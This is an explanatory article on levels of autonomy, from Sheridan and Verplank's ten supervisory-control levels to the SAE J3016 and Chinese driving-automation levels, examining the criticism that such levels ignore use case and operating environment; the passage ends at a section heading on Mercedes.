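# Levels of autonomy for road vehicles and military systems, and the criticism that they ignore use and environment

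## What levels of autonomy are meant to describe

A level of autonomy describes how a machine and the people in charge of it divide the work of running it. A typical scale ranges from a person doing everything to the machine doing everything. Car makers and regulators grade vehicles that steer themselves, armed forces have graded drones, and a related set of categories sorts weapons by how much control a person keeps over each attack. Critics object that levels leave out what the machine is for and where it works, so two machines at the same level can need very different oversight. Whether the objection is fair depends partly on what the early scales measured and why their makers created them.

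A drone that can land itself might do so in light wind on a quiet runway, where the landing strip is fixed and nobody is nearby. It might also land on a ship under way, where the landing spot moves forward, rises and falls with the swell, and may be a few metres from the crew. The US Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) listed automated take-off and landing among the proven capabilities that the American armed forces were underusing.

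Automation is the performance by a machine of a function that a person could perform, such as measuring height or correcting the descent during a landing. Autonomy is harder to define, but broadly it is a system's capacity to carry out delegated functions within set bounds without step-by-step human control. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed engineers working on such systems, reports that NASA defines autonomy as the ability to achieve goals while operating independently of external control. The paper also distinguishes automated systems, which run through a fixed sequence of actions, from autonomous ones, which work out how to reach a goal. By this definition, a drone that flies a pre-set glide path to a runway is automated, while one that tracks a ship's deck and times its own descent is autonomous. Writers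 on levels seldom keep to this distinction. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) uses the combined term "automation/autonomy", and some papers call the same scale "levels of automation" while others call it "levels of autonomy".

Critics say the grades leave out the use case and the operating environment. A use case is the purpose a system serves, for whom, and in what kind of task or mission, such as bringing a mapping company's drone home at the end of the day or recovering a naval scout that has fuel for one more attempt. The operating environment is the set of physical, traffic, electronic or combat conditions in which the system works. For the drone, these include wind, deck motion, other aircraft and any jamming of satellite navigation. Either can change without the other. A ship landing may be a test on a calm afternoon with a spare drone in the hangar, or the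 only way to get the day's reconnaissance back.

### Deciding who does what

Designing an automated system involves deciding which functions the human performs, which the machine performs and which they share. Engineers call this function allocation, and they were arguing about it long before anyone sorted the results into numbered levels. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts published a list of what people do better and what machines do better. The version in Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* lists improvising, perceiving patterns and exercising judgment as human strengths, and responding quickly to control signals and applying force smoothly as machine strengths. A designer who followed it would let the drone make the rapid corrections near the ground and let a person judge whether the deck is clear.

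Fitts's list is badly out of date. Sheridan points out in *Automation as alien* that sensors and computers now clearly exceed people at many of the things Fitts reserved for people, and he says automated aids have become standard in tasks such as aircraft landing. Engineers have met several times to agree on a replacement, without much success.

A cruder method is to automate whatever the technology permits and leave the rest to the human. Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, call this "leftover" allocation and argue that it tends to produce an incoherent job. The human usually has to monitor the automation for rare situations it can't handle, and people are poor at staying vigilant for long. For the drone, the human would have to watch forty uneventful landings and still be ready to intervene when the forty-first goes wrong.

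Sheridan, whose name is on the best-known scale, came to doubt that there is a formula for function allocation. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* includes his comment from a journal's special issue on the subject. He suggests that a science of function allocation "may be an unachievable objective" and expects the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error.

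### Supervisory control and the ten levels

The scale came out of work on undersea robots by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their 1978 technical report, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, covers the remote control of underwater vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and moving parts that a person operates from a distance. Steering one continuously is laborious when the water is murky and signals are delayed or noisy. One remedy is to have a computer on the machine handle short stretches of the work.

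That arrangement is supervisory control. The person sets a goal, the computer pursues it for a while under restricted conditions, and the person watches and occasionally steps in to correct, reprogram or take over. An experimental arm at MIT in those years worked this way. The operator guided the arm through unscrewing a nut and stored the positions under push-buttons. The computer then repeated the routine, testing after each turn whether the nut had come free, and the operator could take control at any point by pulling on the control stick.

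The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes a growing class of jobs in which people have "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". A drone operator who presses "land" and then watches a screen has this kind of job.

The scale ranked the many degrees of supervisory control. According to Sheridan's later book, he and Verplank proposed it to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not. The paraphrase below follows the later wording that most people now cite, which Shneiderman reproduces from a 2000 paper.

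| Level | What the computer does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Sets out all the options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses among them and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Follows the suggestion or not, and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion once the human agrees | Approves or refuses |
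| 6 | Gives notice, waits a limited time, then acts | Can veto within that time |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learns of the action afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only when its own program selects the event | Learns what the computer passes on |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | Has no part |

At the low levels, 1 to 4, the computer at most advises the operator. A drone at level 4 might recommend breaking off the approach and going round again, but the operator would still have to fly the manoeuvre.

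At the middle levels, the computer carries out the action, subject to the human's approval or veto. If the operator does nothing, a drone at level 5 doesn't land, while a drone at level 6 does. How useful the veto is depends on the setting. Over a runway, the operator may have most of a minute to use it. If the ship's deck steadies for only two or three seconds, the operator has almost no chance to use it, though the drone is still at level 6.

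Below level 7, the levels differ in how much authority the human has over an action. From level 7 upwards, the human has no say before the system acts, and the levels differ mainly in what the human is told about the action. The numbers put the levels in order, but the step from 5 to 6 is a different kind of change from the step from 8 to 9, so averaging the numbers would make little sense.

### Four stages, four grades

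Most of the ten levels concern a single choice and its execution, with little about who gathers the facts or works out what they mean. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) helped to fill this gap by separating four stages of work: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage is graded separately, from fully manual to fully automatic, so one system can have a different level at each stage. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens offered the model as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far because, they wrote, automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

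Suppose a manufacturer builds the landing drone as follows. The grades are approximate because the ten levels describe decisions better than sensing.

- **Acquiring information: high.** The drone reads its position, height and speed without help, and the operator sees the raw figures only on request, which is close to level 8.
- **Analysing it: middling.** Software predicts the touchdown point and warns of crosswind, but the operator has to look at the video and judge whether the landing area is clear.
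- **Choosing an action: level 5.** The drone proposes to land and waits for the operator's approval.
- **Carrying it out: high.** Once it has approval the drone flies the whole descent and reports when it is down, as at level 7.

No single level describes this drone well. A salesman could quote the 8 and a cautious regulator the 5, and each would be partly right. The grades can also change during one landing, because the operator may be able to approve the drone's actions on the approach but not in the last few metres, where no one could react in time.

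If the same drone is sent to the ship and the designers don't change who does what, all four grades stay the same. Yet the sensors must follow a moving deck, the software must predict the swell, and the operator must judge from a tilting picture whether the area is clear. The designers may instead decide that approval takes longer than the deck stays level and let the drone choose its own moment, which raises the third grade from 5 to 7. In that case the environment has changed the grade, but someone who sees only the new number can't tell whether a rough sea forced the change or better software allowed it.

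Engineers still find the four stages useful. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues used them in a 2019 survey to sort the tasks of autonomous components, and asked about each component's level of autonomy.

### Describing, classifying and setting goals

People have used scales of this kind for three purposes. The most modest is to describe a moment of interaction, as in "during the final descent the drone acts first and reports afterwards". Another is to classify a product so that buyers and regulators can refer to it by one label. The six driving levels published by SAE International, an engineering standards body, serve this purpose for cars. The most ambitious is to set a development goal, as when a programme office asks for level 6 now and level 8 in five years.

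These purposes have different requirements. A level used as a description can change from second to second. A product label must stay fixed, so somebody has to decide which moment or function determines it. Only a development goal assumes that a higher level is worth having, and even then the goal need not be the highest level. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues mention a NASA assessment tool designed to find the level that best serves cost, safety and efficiency for a given function, which could be a low level for some functions.

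Sheridan and Verplank built their scale for description, as Sheridan has said repeatedly. In his book, he answers the complaint that the scale gives designers no guidance by saying that the original paper was never meant to give any. Canellas and Haga quote him as saying in 2018 that levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation". Shneiderman reports that Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected. These statements call for some caution because Sheridan was looking back on his own work after two decades or more.

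Shneiderman, by contrast, calls computer autonomy the central goal of the ten levels, and thinks even the four-stage version implies that designers should aim for full automation. He has a point about the effect, since ranking levels from low to high encourages designers to aim for the top. The ranking also implies that more automation must reduce human control. Shneiderman disputes this, because a surgical robot is highly automated and gives the surgeon finer control of the incision. But his reading of what Sheridan and Verplank wanted in 1978 looks doubtful. They held that nobody yet knew how to build fully autonomous undersea robots, and they favoured giving a human operator modest computer help. Their abstract also lists "task demands" for search, recovery and manipulation as a factor separate from the degree of automation. Later users lost this factor when they took the list of levels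 without the rest of the report. By 2012 the Defense Science Board was advising the Pentagon that the levels approach had misled designers.

The criticism is that a grade of how work is divided between human and machine does not measure how hard, dangerous or useful that work is in a given setting. The drone that lands at level 7 may be a convenience on concrete, but at the same level it may kill someone on a crowded deck. Adding a second scale does not solve this by itself. Shneiderman grades human control and automation separately, but his chart places the mousetrap with the land mine, where both are low, and the pacemaker with the defensive weapon, where automation is high and human control is low. He discusses the stakes of different applications and how settled their conditions are in the text, because the chart does not show them. A defender of levels can fairly reply that a scale need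 not measure everything that matters. That reply works when people use the grade for description, but it gets weaker when a regulator or buyer treats the grade as a summary of how much oversight the machine needs.

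## How the SAE standard assigns a driving level

Car makers and regulators take their driving levels from J3016, which SAE International first issued in January 2014. SAE prepared the latest edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The standard has six levels, from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full driving automation). A manufacturer finds a feature's level by answering up to five questions about how the feature and the human share the driving.

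### The parts of driving

The questions rely on a few definitions, starting with the dynamic driving task (DDT), which is the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic. It covers steering, speed control, watching the road, responding to what is there, planning manoeuvres and signalling. Choosing a destination or a route isn't part of it, so a satnav doesn't automate any of the DDT.

SAE has a separate term, object and event detection and response (OEDR), for watching the road and responding to it. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, told Brooke and Visnic, two editors at SAE's media arm, that OEDR is the hard part of the technical problem. A car can stay in its lane and keep its distance from other cars for hours and still fail to recognise a ladder lying on the road.

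Fallback is what the driver or the system must do when the automation fails or leaves the conditions it was designed for. Either a person carries on driving, or the vehicle comes to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash. The vehicle may stop on the hard shoulder, or in its lane if there is nowhere better. The conditions the automation was designed for make up its operational design domain (ODD), which can include road type, weather, daylight, speed and place.

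A feature must also work on a sustained basis, meaning it keeps responding to events as they happen. Automatic emergency braking acts only for a moment, so a car with excellent emergency braking and no other automation is at Level 0. Ordinary cruise control is also at Level 0, because it holds a set speed whatever the car in front does.

### Five questions

In *Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables*, Ford engineer Tellis put the questions into a flow chart for designers. Tellis was presenting the work of a consortium of six carmakers, and SAE drew on lessons from the same project for J3016. The table paraphrases the chart.

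| Question about the feature | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| Does it control steering or speed on a sustained basis, responding to objects and events? | Level 0 | Go on |
| Does it control both at once? | Level 1 | Go on |
| Must the driver supervise it in normal operation? | Go on | Level 2 |
| Does it rely on a person for the fallback? | Go on | Level 3 |
| Is its ODD limited? | Level 5 | Level 4 |

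If the driver still has to supervise the feature by watching the road, the feature performs only part of the DDT, however well it steers. SAE draws its main dividing line between features that perform part of the DDT and those that perform all of it. It calls Level 1 and 2 features "driver support" and reserves the term "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5, where the system does all the driving while it is on.

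The operational design domain (ODD) affects the level only in the last question, which asks whether the ODD is limited, although every feature from Level 1 to Level 4 has a limited ODD. A Level 4 feature might work across a large city or only in one car park, and the answer is "yes" for both. SAE therefore holds that an accurate description needs both the level and the ODD, and calls the pair a "usage specification". Critics object that people quote the level without the ODD, which hides the operating conditions.

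Level 5 has an unlimited ODD, but some limits are still allowed. The system only has to drive wherever a typically skilled driver reasonably could, so it may pull over and wait in a white-out or a flood. A company could also confine a Level 5 vehicle to the United States for legal or business reasons without changing its level, because the restriction wouldn't come from the technology.

### Four features, step by step

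**Adaptive cruise control** adjusts the car's speed on a sustained basis to keep a gap behind the car in front. The driver still steers, so the second question puts it at Level 1. A driver who looks at a phone is negligent but is still the driver, and the feature stays at Level 1. Tellis applies levels to all the functions that a driver can engage at the same time, whichever system provides them, so adaptive cruise control and a lane-centring feature that can be used together would count as Level 2.

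**A hands-free motorway assistant** controls steering and speed together, which takes it past the second question. Wendling classes one example, General Motors' Super Cruise, as Level 2 because it doesn't perform the complete OEDR and can't guarantee a warning when something goes wrong. The driver has to be ready to respond if another car cuts in or something falls off a truck, so a camera checks the driver's face and the system switches off if their attention lapses. None of the five questions is about the driver's hands, so a hands-free system can still be Level 2 if the driver has to watch the road.

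A traffic-jam system that lets the driver look away performs the whole dynamic driving task (DDT) in dense motorway traffic, so it needs no supervision. When the traffic clears, the system reaches the edge of its operational design domain (ODD) and asks the human to take over. It is Level 3 because it relies on a person for the fallback. SAE calls this person the "fallback-ready user". The user needn't watch the road, but must notice and respond to the request, and must also notice an obvious failure, such as a burst tyre, even without an alert. SAE compares this kind of noticing to hearing a telephone ring, which people can do without monitoring the telephone.

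The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. It may even be able to stop by itself on the hard shoulder if one is free. That wouldn't make it Level 4, because it might fail on a bridge with no shoulder and need the human to take over.

Tellis compares how three versions of a traffic-jam assistant handle a problem outside the operational design domain (ODD), such as debris falling from a truck. With the Level 2 version, the driver has to spot the debris. The Level 3 version must detect that it is reaching its limits early enough for a driver who wasn't watching to take over. The Level 4 version has to find a safe place to stop, and may keep control if handing it over would be dangerous. Tellis says Level 3 needs sensing as good as Level 4's, except for finding the safe place. Tellis also concluded that returning the Level 3 driver's attention to the road "requires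 invention", so the carmakers had defined the driver's role before they knew how to support it.

**A driverless taxi in one city** performs the DDT and its own fallback, but only within that city, so it is Level 4. A taxi with an empty driver's seat can still be Level 3, because the person who performs the fallback may be somewhere else. Wendling imagines a taxi that has to cross a double yellow line to get round a double-parked vehicle. If someone in an operations centre steers it with a joystick, that is remote driving and the taxi is Level 3. If that person sends instructions and the taxi carries out the manoeuvre itself, that is remote assistance and the taxi is Level 4.

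The written standard seems less strict than her example suggests. In one SAE example, a Level 4 delivery vehicle parks itself after a failure, and a remote driver then takes it back to its yard. The vehicle stays at Level 4 because it had already reached safety without help. By the same reasoning, a taxi that had stopped safely behind the obstruction might also keep its level while someone drove it past.

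### Features, promises and performance

The SAE standard assigns a level to a feature while it is engaged, and usually not to the car as a whole. One car may offer Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 motorway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam system and Level 4 valet parking, and its owner can switch them all off and drive at Level 0. The phrase "a Level 3 car" is therefore misleading, and SAE recommends "Level 3 ADS-equipped vehicle" (ADS stands for automated driving system). In a taxi built only for driverless operation, the feature and the vehicle effectively have the same level.

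SAE also avoids the word "autonomous", which some people use only for Level 5 and others use for every level. SAE argues that even the most advanced system isn't self-governing, since it runs on algorithms and obeys its users' commands.

The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do. SAE holds that no set of tests could conclusively identify a level, so an outsider can't establish one by watching the car. A Level 4 prototype stays at Level 4 even if a test driver supervises every kilometre, because the supervision is part of the testing, not the finished design. A Level 5 feature also stays at Level 5 if it meets one road it can't handle. The design determines the user's role too, so someone who falls asleep behind the wheel with a Level 3 system engaged is still defined as the fallback-ready user, even though they aren't ready to take over.

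*Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to J3016, says that a developer who states a level and an operational design domain "makes a promise to the public" about what the feature can do. A buyer or regulator needs to know what the promise is, but also needs separate evidence that the feature works as promised.

The level can't provide that evidence because it measures neither safety nor performance. J3016 imposes no requirements on any vehicle. If a supposed Level 4 feature sometimes needs a remote person to perform the fallback, it should be classified as Level 3, and SAE warns against calling it "unsafe" or "non-compliant" for that reason. The five questions don't rule out a badly made Level 4 feature that crashes more often than a good Level 2 one.

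SAE also calls the levels nominal rather than ordinal, meaning that the numbers are names and don't rank anything. This is only half convincing, because the numbers do follow an order, even though they don't rank merit or sophistication. The system takes over more of the driving at each step up to Level 4, and Level 5 removes the limits on where it can drive. SAE itself describes a "step-wise progression through the levels". It has a better reason to ban fractions such as 2.5, which would blur who is responsible for the fallback. Wendling rejects "Level 2-Plus", a label some suppliers use, for the same reason.

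### From BASt to the 2021 edition

SAE largely adopted a set of levels that Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) had published in a study of the legal consequences of vehicle automation. SAE added a sixth level for full driving automation, along with definitions of terms such as the DDT and the minimal risk condition. "Full automation" meant different things in the two schemes, because BASt used it for roughly what SAE calls Level 4.

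The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), published its own scale in 2013, with levels from 0 to 4. Unlike SAE's scale, it had no separate top level for a system that could drive in all conditions. The US government later adopted SAE's levels. Truckinginfo's *SAE International Clarifies Levels of Driving Automation in New Chart* reports that the Department of Transportation used all six SAE levels in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy.

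The first edition of J3016 described operating conditions as "driving modes". SAE replaced the term with the ODD in the 2016 edition because "driving mode" was imprecise and left out many relevant conditions. A maker can describe a feature as working in motorway mode without mentioning rain, darkness or worn lane markings, all of which can be part of an ODD. The ODD describes the environment much more fully, but the levels still distinguish only between limited and unlimited ODDs.

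SAE revised the standard in June 2018. According to Truckinginfo, SAE's new chart for the public used blue and green to separate features that need human supervision from those that don't.

The 2021 edition was a larger revision, written by a joint SAE International and ISO group with members from nine countries. Wendling says the group removed a fair amount of North American jargon. It also clarified the boundary between Levels 3 and 4 and added definitions of remote driving and remote assistance. Earlier editions restricted vehicles built for driverless operation to Levels 4 and 5, but the 2021 edition also allows them at Level 3 if a remote person can respond to requests and notice obvious failures.

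ISO publishes an equivalent text, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021). A revision has been under way since August 2023, according to the German standards body's project page, DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, which lists a committee draft as the planned document. In September 2026, the British Standards Institution's catalogue still listed the 2021 edition as current, though under review.

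### China's national levels

China has its own six-level standard, GB/T 40429. The title page of the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Taxonomy of Driving Automation for Vehicles* (2021) gives its starting date as 1 March 2022. Sina's *自动驾驶国内新标准即将实施,对比国外标准有何不同?* (2026), a news article of 27 June 2026, gives the same date but presents the standard as new and about to take effect, although it had been in force for more than four years.

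*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online list of the country's rules, describes the Chinese levels as "broadly paralleling" SAE's. The differences are mostly at the edges:

| Matter | SAE J3016 | China's GB/T 40429 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | No driving automation | Emergency assistance, such as hazard warnings and brief interventions |
| Name of Level 2 | Partial driving automation | Combined driver assistance |
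| Level 3, if the human ignores a request to take over | The vehicle may have a strategy for stopping | The system must act to reduce the risk |

The Chinese name for Level 2 seems better for drivers because it doesn't suggest that the car is driving itself. The rule for an unanswered request at Level 3 matters more, because SAE only describes what a Level 3 feature is, while the Chinese standard also sets a requirement for what the feature must do. According to Sina, the Chinese standard also counts the state of the people in the car among the operating conditions, so a Level 4 system has to reduce the risk if their condition falls outside what it was designed for. Sina's comparison is less reliable on SAE, since it describes the driver as sharing control at Level 3, whereas J3016 gives the whole DDT to the system.

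In June 2026, China published a draft safety standard for automated driving systems. Internet Info Agency (2026) describes it as the country's first mandatory national standard specifically for Levels 3 and 4, planned to take effect on 1 July 2027. A separate draft covers Level 2 and, according to Xinhua's *China seeks public opinion on national standard for L2 driver assistance systems* (2026), stresses that drivers must remain actively engaged. The Chinese authorities use the levels to decide which rules apply to a feature, and put most of the safety requirements in other documents.

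### The authors' case for levels

SAE intends the levels to clarify the driver's role, help lawmakers decide which systems a rule covers, give engineers a framework for specifications, and save everyone time. Tellis adds customer training, reasoning that the driver's role changes with the level and people need to know how to use what they have bought.

A manufacturer could advertise all three traffic-jam assistants as handling stop-and-go traffic, and a test drive on a quiet day might not reveal any difference. Buyers can tell from the level whether they must watch the road, stay available to take over, or do neither. A regulator who wants to require driver monitoring can write the rule for Levels 2 and 3 without listing every product.

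Wendling defends J3016 as a convention that "could be other than it is" but is comprehensive and coherent. Without it, she says, people couldn't even have their arguments about automation. She compares it to a constitution that other SAE committees fill in with more detailed definitions. She also calls it an engineering standard that isn't really aimed at the general public, although SAE says it is meant to serve law, the media and public discourse as well as engineering. An engineer who reads all 41 pages will know to ask for the ODD and not to mistake a level for a safety rating, but most people who hear "Level 4" will never have seen the document.

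## Why the same driving level can describe very different uses

Airports have run driverless shuttles for decades on fixed routes that are closed to other traffic and sheltered from the weather. SAE International classes these shuttles as Level 4. *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (Betz, Lutwitzi and Peters, 2024) gives the same level to the robotaxis that Waymo has run commercially in San Francisco since August 2023, among cyclists, delivery vans and pedestrians. The level is right in both cases, because each vehicle does all its own driving and its own fallback. But the level doesn't describe these differences in environment, so a city council would learn very little from it when deciding whether to allow either vehicle.

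### Two axes and one number

The critics' argument has five steps:

1. A feature's level depends only on the answers to SAE's five questions.
2. The only question about operating conditions asks whether the operational design domain (ODD) is limited, and it serves only to separate Level 4 from Level 5.
3. Two features that divide the driving in the same way therefore get the same level, however much their ODDs differ in size or difficulty.
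4. The oversight a feature needs depends partly on its ODD.
5. Two features at the same level can therefore need very different oversight.

The argument up to the third step follows from the standard. Tellis tells designers that levels apply "independent of operational design domain restrictions". The claim about oversight needs support from outside the standard, but a hypothetical example shows why it is plausible.

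Suppose a city has two driverless services. A shuttle runs at 20 km/h in a fenced lane, on a fixed loop that links the station, the hospital and the main shopping street. A robotaxi goes anywhere within the city limits at up to 50 km/h. A resident who lives beside the station makes 20 one-way trips a week: ten to and from work across town, four to and from the shops, four to and from friends elsewhere in the city, and two to and from her parents' village. The shuttle could carry her on three of the shopping trips, but she makes the fourth after dark, when it doesn't run. The robotaxi could carry her on all 18 trips within the city, but not to or from the village.

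| | Shuttle | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| SAE level | 4 | 4 |
| Top speed | 20 km/h | 50 km/h |
| Road users it meets | Other shuttles | Cars, lorries, cyclists, pedestrians |
| Weather and light | Dry, daylight | Day and night, rain, no ice or snow |
| Braking distance from top speed | About 3 m | About 19 m |
| Share of the resident's trips | 3 of 20 (15%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |

The braking distances are calculated as if both vehicles slow by 5 metres per second every second. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a vehicle going two and a half times as fast needs just over six times as much room to brake.

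The two vehicles also need different fallbacks. If the shuttle fails, it can stop where it is, because the only thing behind it is another shuttle run by the same operator. The robotaxi has to find a place to stop that isn't a junction, a tram line or the exit of a fire station, perhaps at night and in the rain. The robotaxi's operator would need far more test evidence, because an inspector could walk the shuttle's whole loop in an afternoon, but nobody can check every street of a city in all conditions. The operator would probably also need an agreement with the police and fire service about stranded cars.

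The level also leaves out the use case. A robotaxi might take one passenger to a café and the next to kidney dialysis. The streets, speed and weather are the same, but a cancelled ride matters much more to the second passenger, who may also need help getting out. *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (Warg, Thorsén et al., 2023) defines a driving feature by its use case, level and operational design domain (ODD) together. The "usage specification" in SAE J3016 contains only the level and the ODD, so it doesn't state what the vehicle is for.

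### SAE's reply

SAE International concedes much of this in J3016. It describes the division of driving between system and user as "orthogonal" to the conditions, meaning that either can vary without the other. Its example is adaptive cruise control, which a maker might design for high speeds only, low speeds only or all speeds. For simplicity, the standard then "collapses these two axes into a single set of levels". SAE explains that it gives less detail about conditions than about roles because the range of possible operational design domains (ODDs) is so wide, and it offers the usage specification as a remedy.

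The airport shuttle is good evidence for SAE's claim that its levels are nominal rather than ordinal. Level 4 shuttles were running long before anyone could buy a Level 3 car, and SAE says a Level 3 feature for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is harder to build than the shuttle.

Critics answer that people will read a sequence from 0 to 5 as a ranking regardless of the standard's wording. To see where each side is right, we can describe a feature as a pair (L, D), where L is its level and D is the set of conditions it can drive in. One feature does at least as much as another if its L is at least as high and its D includes everything in the other's D.

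- If two features have the same D, the one with the higher L takes on more of the driving. The levels rank them.
- If they have the same L, the one with the larger D drives in more places. The level is silent about this.
- If one has the higher L and the other covers conditions that the first can't handle, neither outranks the other.

The airport shuttle and the open-road Level 3 car illustrate the last case. The levels therefore rank features that share an ODD but give no overall ranking when the ODDs differ. This may explain why a document that denies any hierarchy also describes a "step-wise progression". However, people mostly use the levels to compare features with different ODDs, where the ranking doesn't hold.

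SAE's reply works only if people quote the level and the ODD together. Specialist journalists often do. BMWBLOG's *BMW Explains Why It’s Dropping Level 3 Self-Driving Tech* (2026) gives the level along with the speed limit, the minimum temperature and the effect of roadworks. Others leave out the ODD, which can produce claims that make no sense as written. auto motor und sport's *Keine Level-3-Autonomie mehr* (January 2026) reports that insiders at Mercedes-Benz think no manufacturer will realistically introduce Level 4 before 2030, and it describes Level 4 as robotaxi-standard autonomy. Waymo had been selling Level 4 rides for more than two years by then. The insiders presumably meant private cars that can drive themselves over a wide area, which specifies an ODD and a use as well as a level. A handful of articles can't show how often people leave out the ODD, but they do show that people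 who know about cars sometimes do it too.

Carmakers' marketing also suggests that the level number alone is not enough. Mercedes calls its newest driver-assistance system "Level 2++", according to Jacobs in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. SAE rules out such labels, but they meet a real need because Level 2 covers both a system that keeps a car in its lane on a motorway and one that handles city junctions. Buyers can infer from the plus signs that the system does more than others at its level, but not what it does or where.

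### Steps on a ladder

Some critics go further and argue that the levels mislead people about progress. Like Shneiderman on the ten levels, they think a ranked scale makes the top level look like the goal, and they add that it suggests automation grows in even steps. They argue that this encourages developers to spend on sensors and computing power, which raise the level, and to give less attention to detailed maps, connected traffic signals and better road layouts, which could make driving easier for a system at any level.

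Railways are the critics' best example. London's Victoria Line has run automatically since 1968, and the Docklands Light Railway has had no drivers on board since it opened in 1987. Fairly simple machinery was enough because the railway controls what is on the track. The engineers removed the driver largely by making the environment easier, which a scale that measures only the division of work between human and machine does not show.

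A car that can handle the wide streets of Phoenix, Arizona, might fail in Rome or New Delhi. Some critics therefore call Level 5 an empty category, since every real system will have limits. John Krafcik, then chief executive of Waymo, made much the same point at a Wall Street Journal event in 2018, saying that autonomy is "always going to have some constraint on it". Betz and colleagues don't expect Level 5 for decades and leave it out of their analysis. SAE's definition is less utopian than the critics suggest, because it makes allowance for white-outs and floods. But nobody can buy a Level 5 vehicle, so the one level that depends on the ODD is empty in practice.

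The complaint about infrastructure is the stronger one. J3016 lists lane markings, roadside barriers and median strips among the things an ODD can include, but it treats them as conditions a feature must be designed for, even though a city could also change them. If a city fenced off a lane for the hypothetical shuttle, a much simpler machine could drive there safely. Yet the shuttle would be Level 4 with or without the fence, as long as it did its own driving and fallback.

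The complaint that the levels give a false picture of progress is harder to prove. Journalists do describe the levels as a ladder. For example, Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* reports that the company could "jump straight to Level 4". But if carmakers based their decisions on the levels, they would keep moving to higher ones. Instead, in 2026, BMW and Mercedes both replaced a Level 3 system with a Level 2 one because they thought more customers would pay for it.

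### Level 3 at 60 km/h

UN Regulation 157 sets the international rules for Level 3 lane-keeping systems. It originally limited them to 60 km/h, but later raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes. Systems designed for either limit are Level 3. The slower system lets the driver read in a traffic jam, while the faster one could let the driver read for most of a journey from Hamburg to Munich. At 130 km/h, however, the car would need nearly five times the distance to brake that it needs at 60 km/h.

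According to S&P Global, the higher limit applies only in countries that have put it into national law. Croatia, the Czech Republic and Germany are among the few that have. The company calls the extension recent, but Betz and colleagues already cited the regulation's 130 km/h limit in 2024. Carmakers therefore knew about the higher international limit at least two years before BMW gave up a system that worked only up to 60 km/h.

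BMW introduced its Personal Pilot L3 in Germany in March 2024, as an option on the 7 Series, its largest saloon. It worked on approved motorways but not in roadworks, at toll plazas, in rain or below 3°C. In March 2026, BMW confirmed that it was dropping the system. Its head of development, Joachim Post, said that "the demand for this was not at a stage where we could be profitable", and that BMW would return to higher levels once it had a feasible business model. Padeanu (2026), in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, reports that BMW's position had not changed by late November, with the option missing from the facelifted 7 Series and development continuing.

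The replacement is a hands-free Level 2 system that BMW first sold in its iX3. The two sources for the comparison below, BMWBLOG and BMWBLOG's *BMW 7 Series Facelift Losing Level 3 Autonomous Driving Tech* (2026), give different prices for the Level 3 option.

| | Personal Pilot L3 | Level 2 system in the iX3 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's eyes | May leave the road | Must stay on the road |
| Top speed | 60 km/h | 130 km/h |
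| Hands-free on | Approved motorways in Germany | Approved motorways in nine European countries |
| Price in Germany | €5,110 or about €6,000 | €1,450 |

The lower-level system works at more than twice the speed of the Level 3 system and in many more places, so neither ranks above the other overall. A buyer who chose by level alone would pick the Level 3 system and have to drive manually on an open motorway.

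Buyers turned down an expensive BMW Level 3 system that worked only in slow traffic and good weather. BMW has never offered them one that works at motorway speeds, so the failure may be due to the system's operational design domain (ODD) rather than its level. The headline of Padeanu's article, that people aren't interested in Level 3, is broader than this evidence supports. Because it mentions only the level, readers can easily blame the level for the failure.

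BMW's Level 2 system also shows how conditions can change while the level stays the same. *BMW Is Bringing Partially Automated Driving To Cities* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that in 2027 the system will assist with turns, intersections and roundabouts in cities. The driver's formal role will be the same as on the motorway, but supervising will be much harder. On a motorway, a driver may have several seconds to notice that the car is drifting, while at a roundabout the driver has to check for cyclists and guess what the car is about to do. According to Warg and colleagues, the researcher Koopman would limit supervised automation to lane keeping and speed control on highways, because he thinks ordinary drivers can't safely back up a system that turns at intersections. This is expert judgement rather than measurement, but if he is right, Level 2 is dangerous at city intersections even though it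 is reasonable on motorways.

SAE expects Level 3 and 4 features to monitor their operational design domain (ODD), the conditions they were designed for, and to prevent operation outside it. It does not expect this of Level 1 and 2 features, so a Level 2 driver may have to notice when the car has left those conditions as well as watch the road.

### Why Mercedes stopped too

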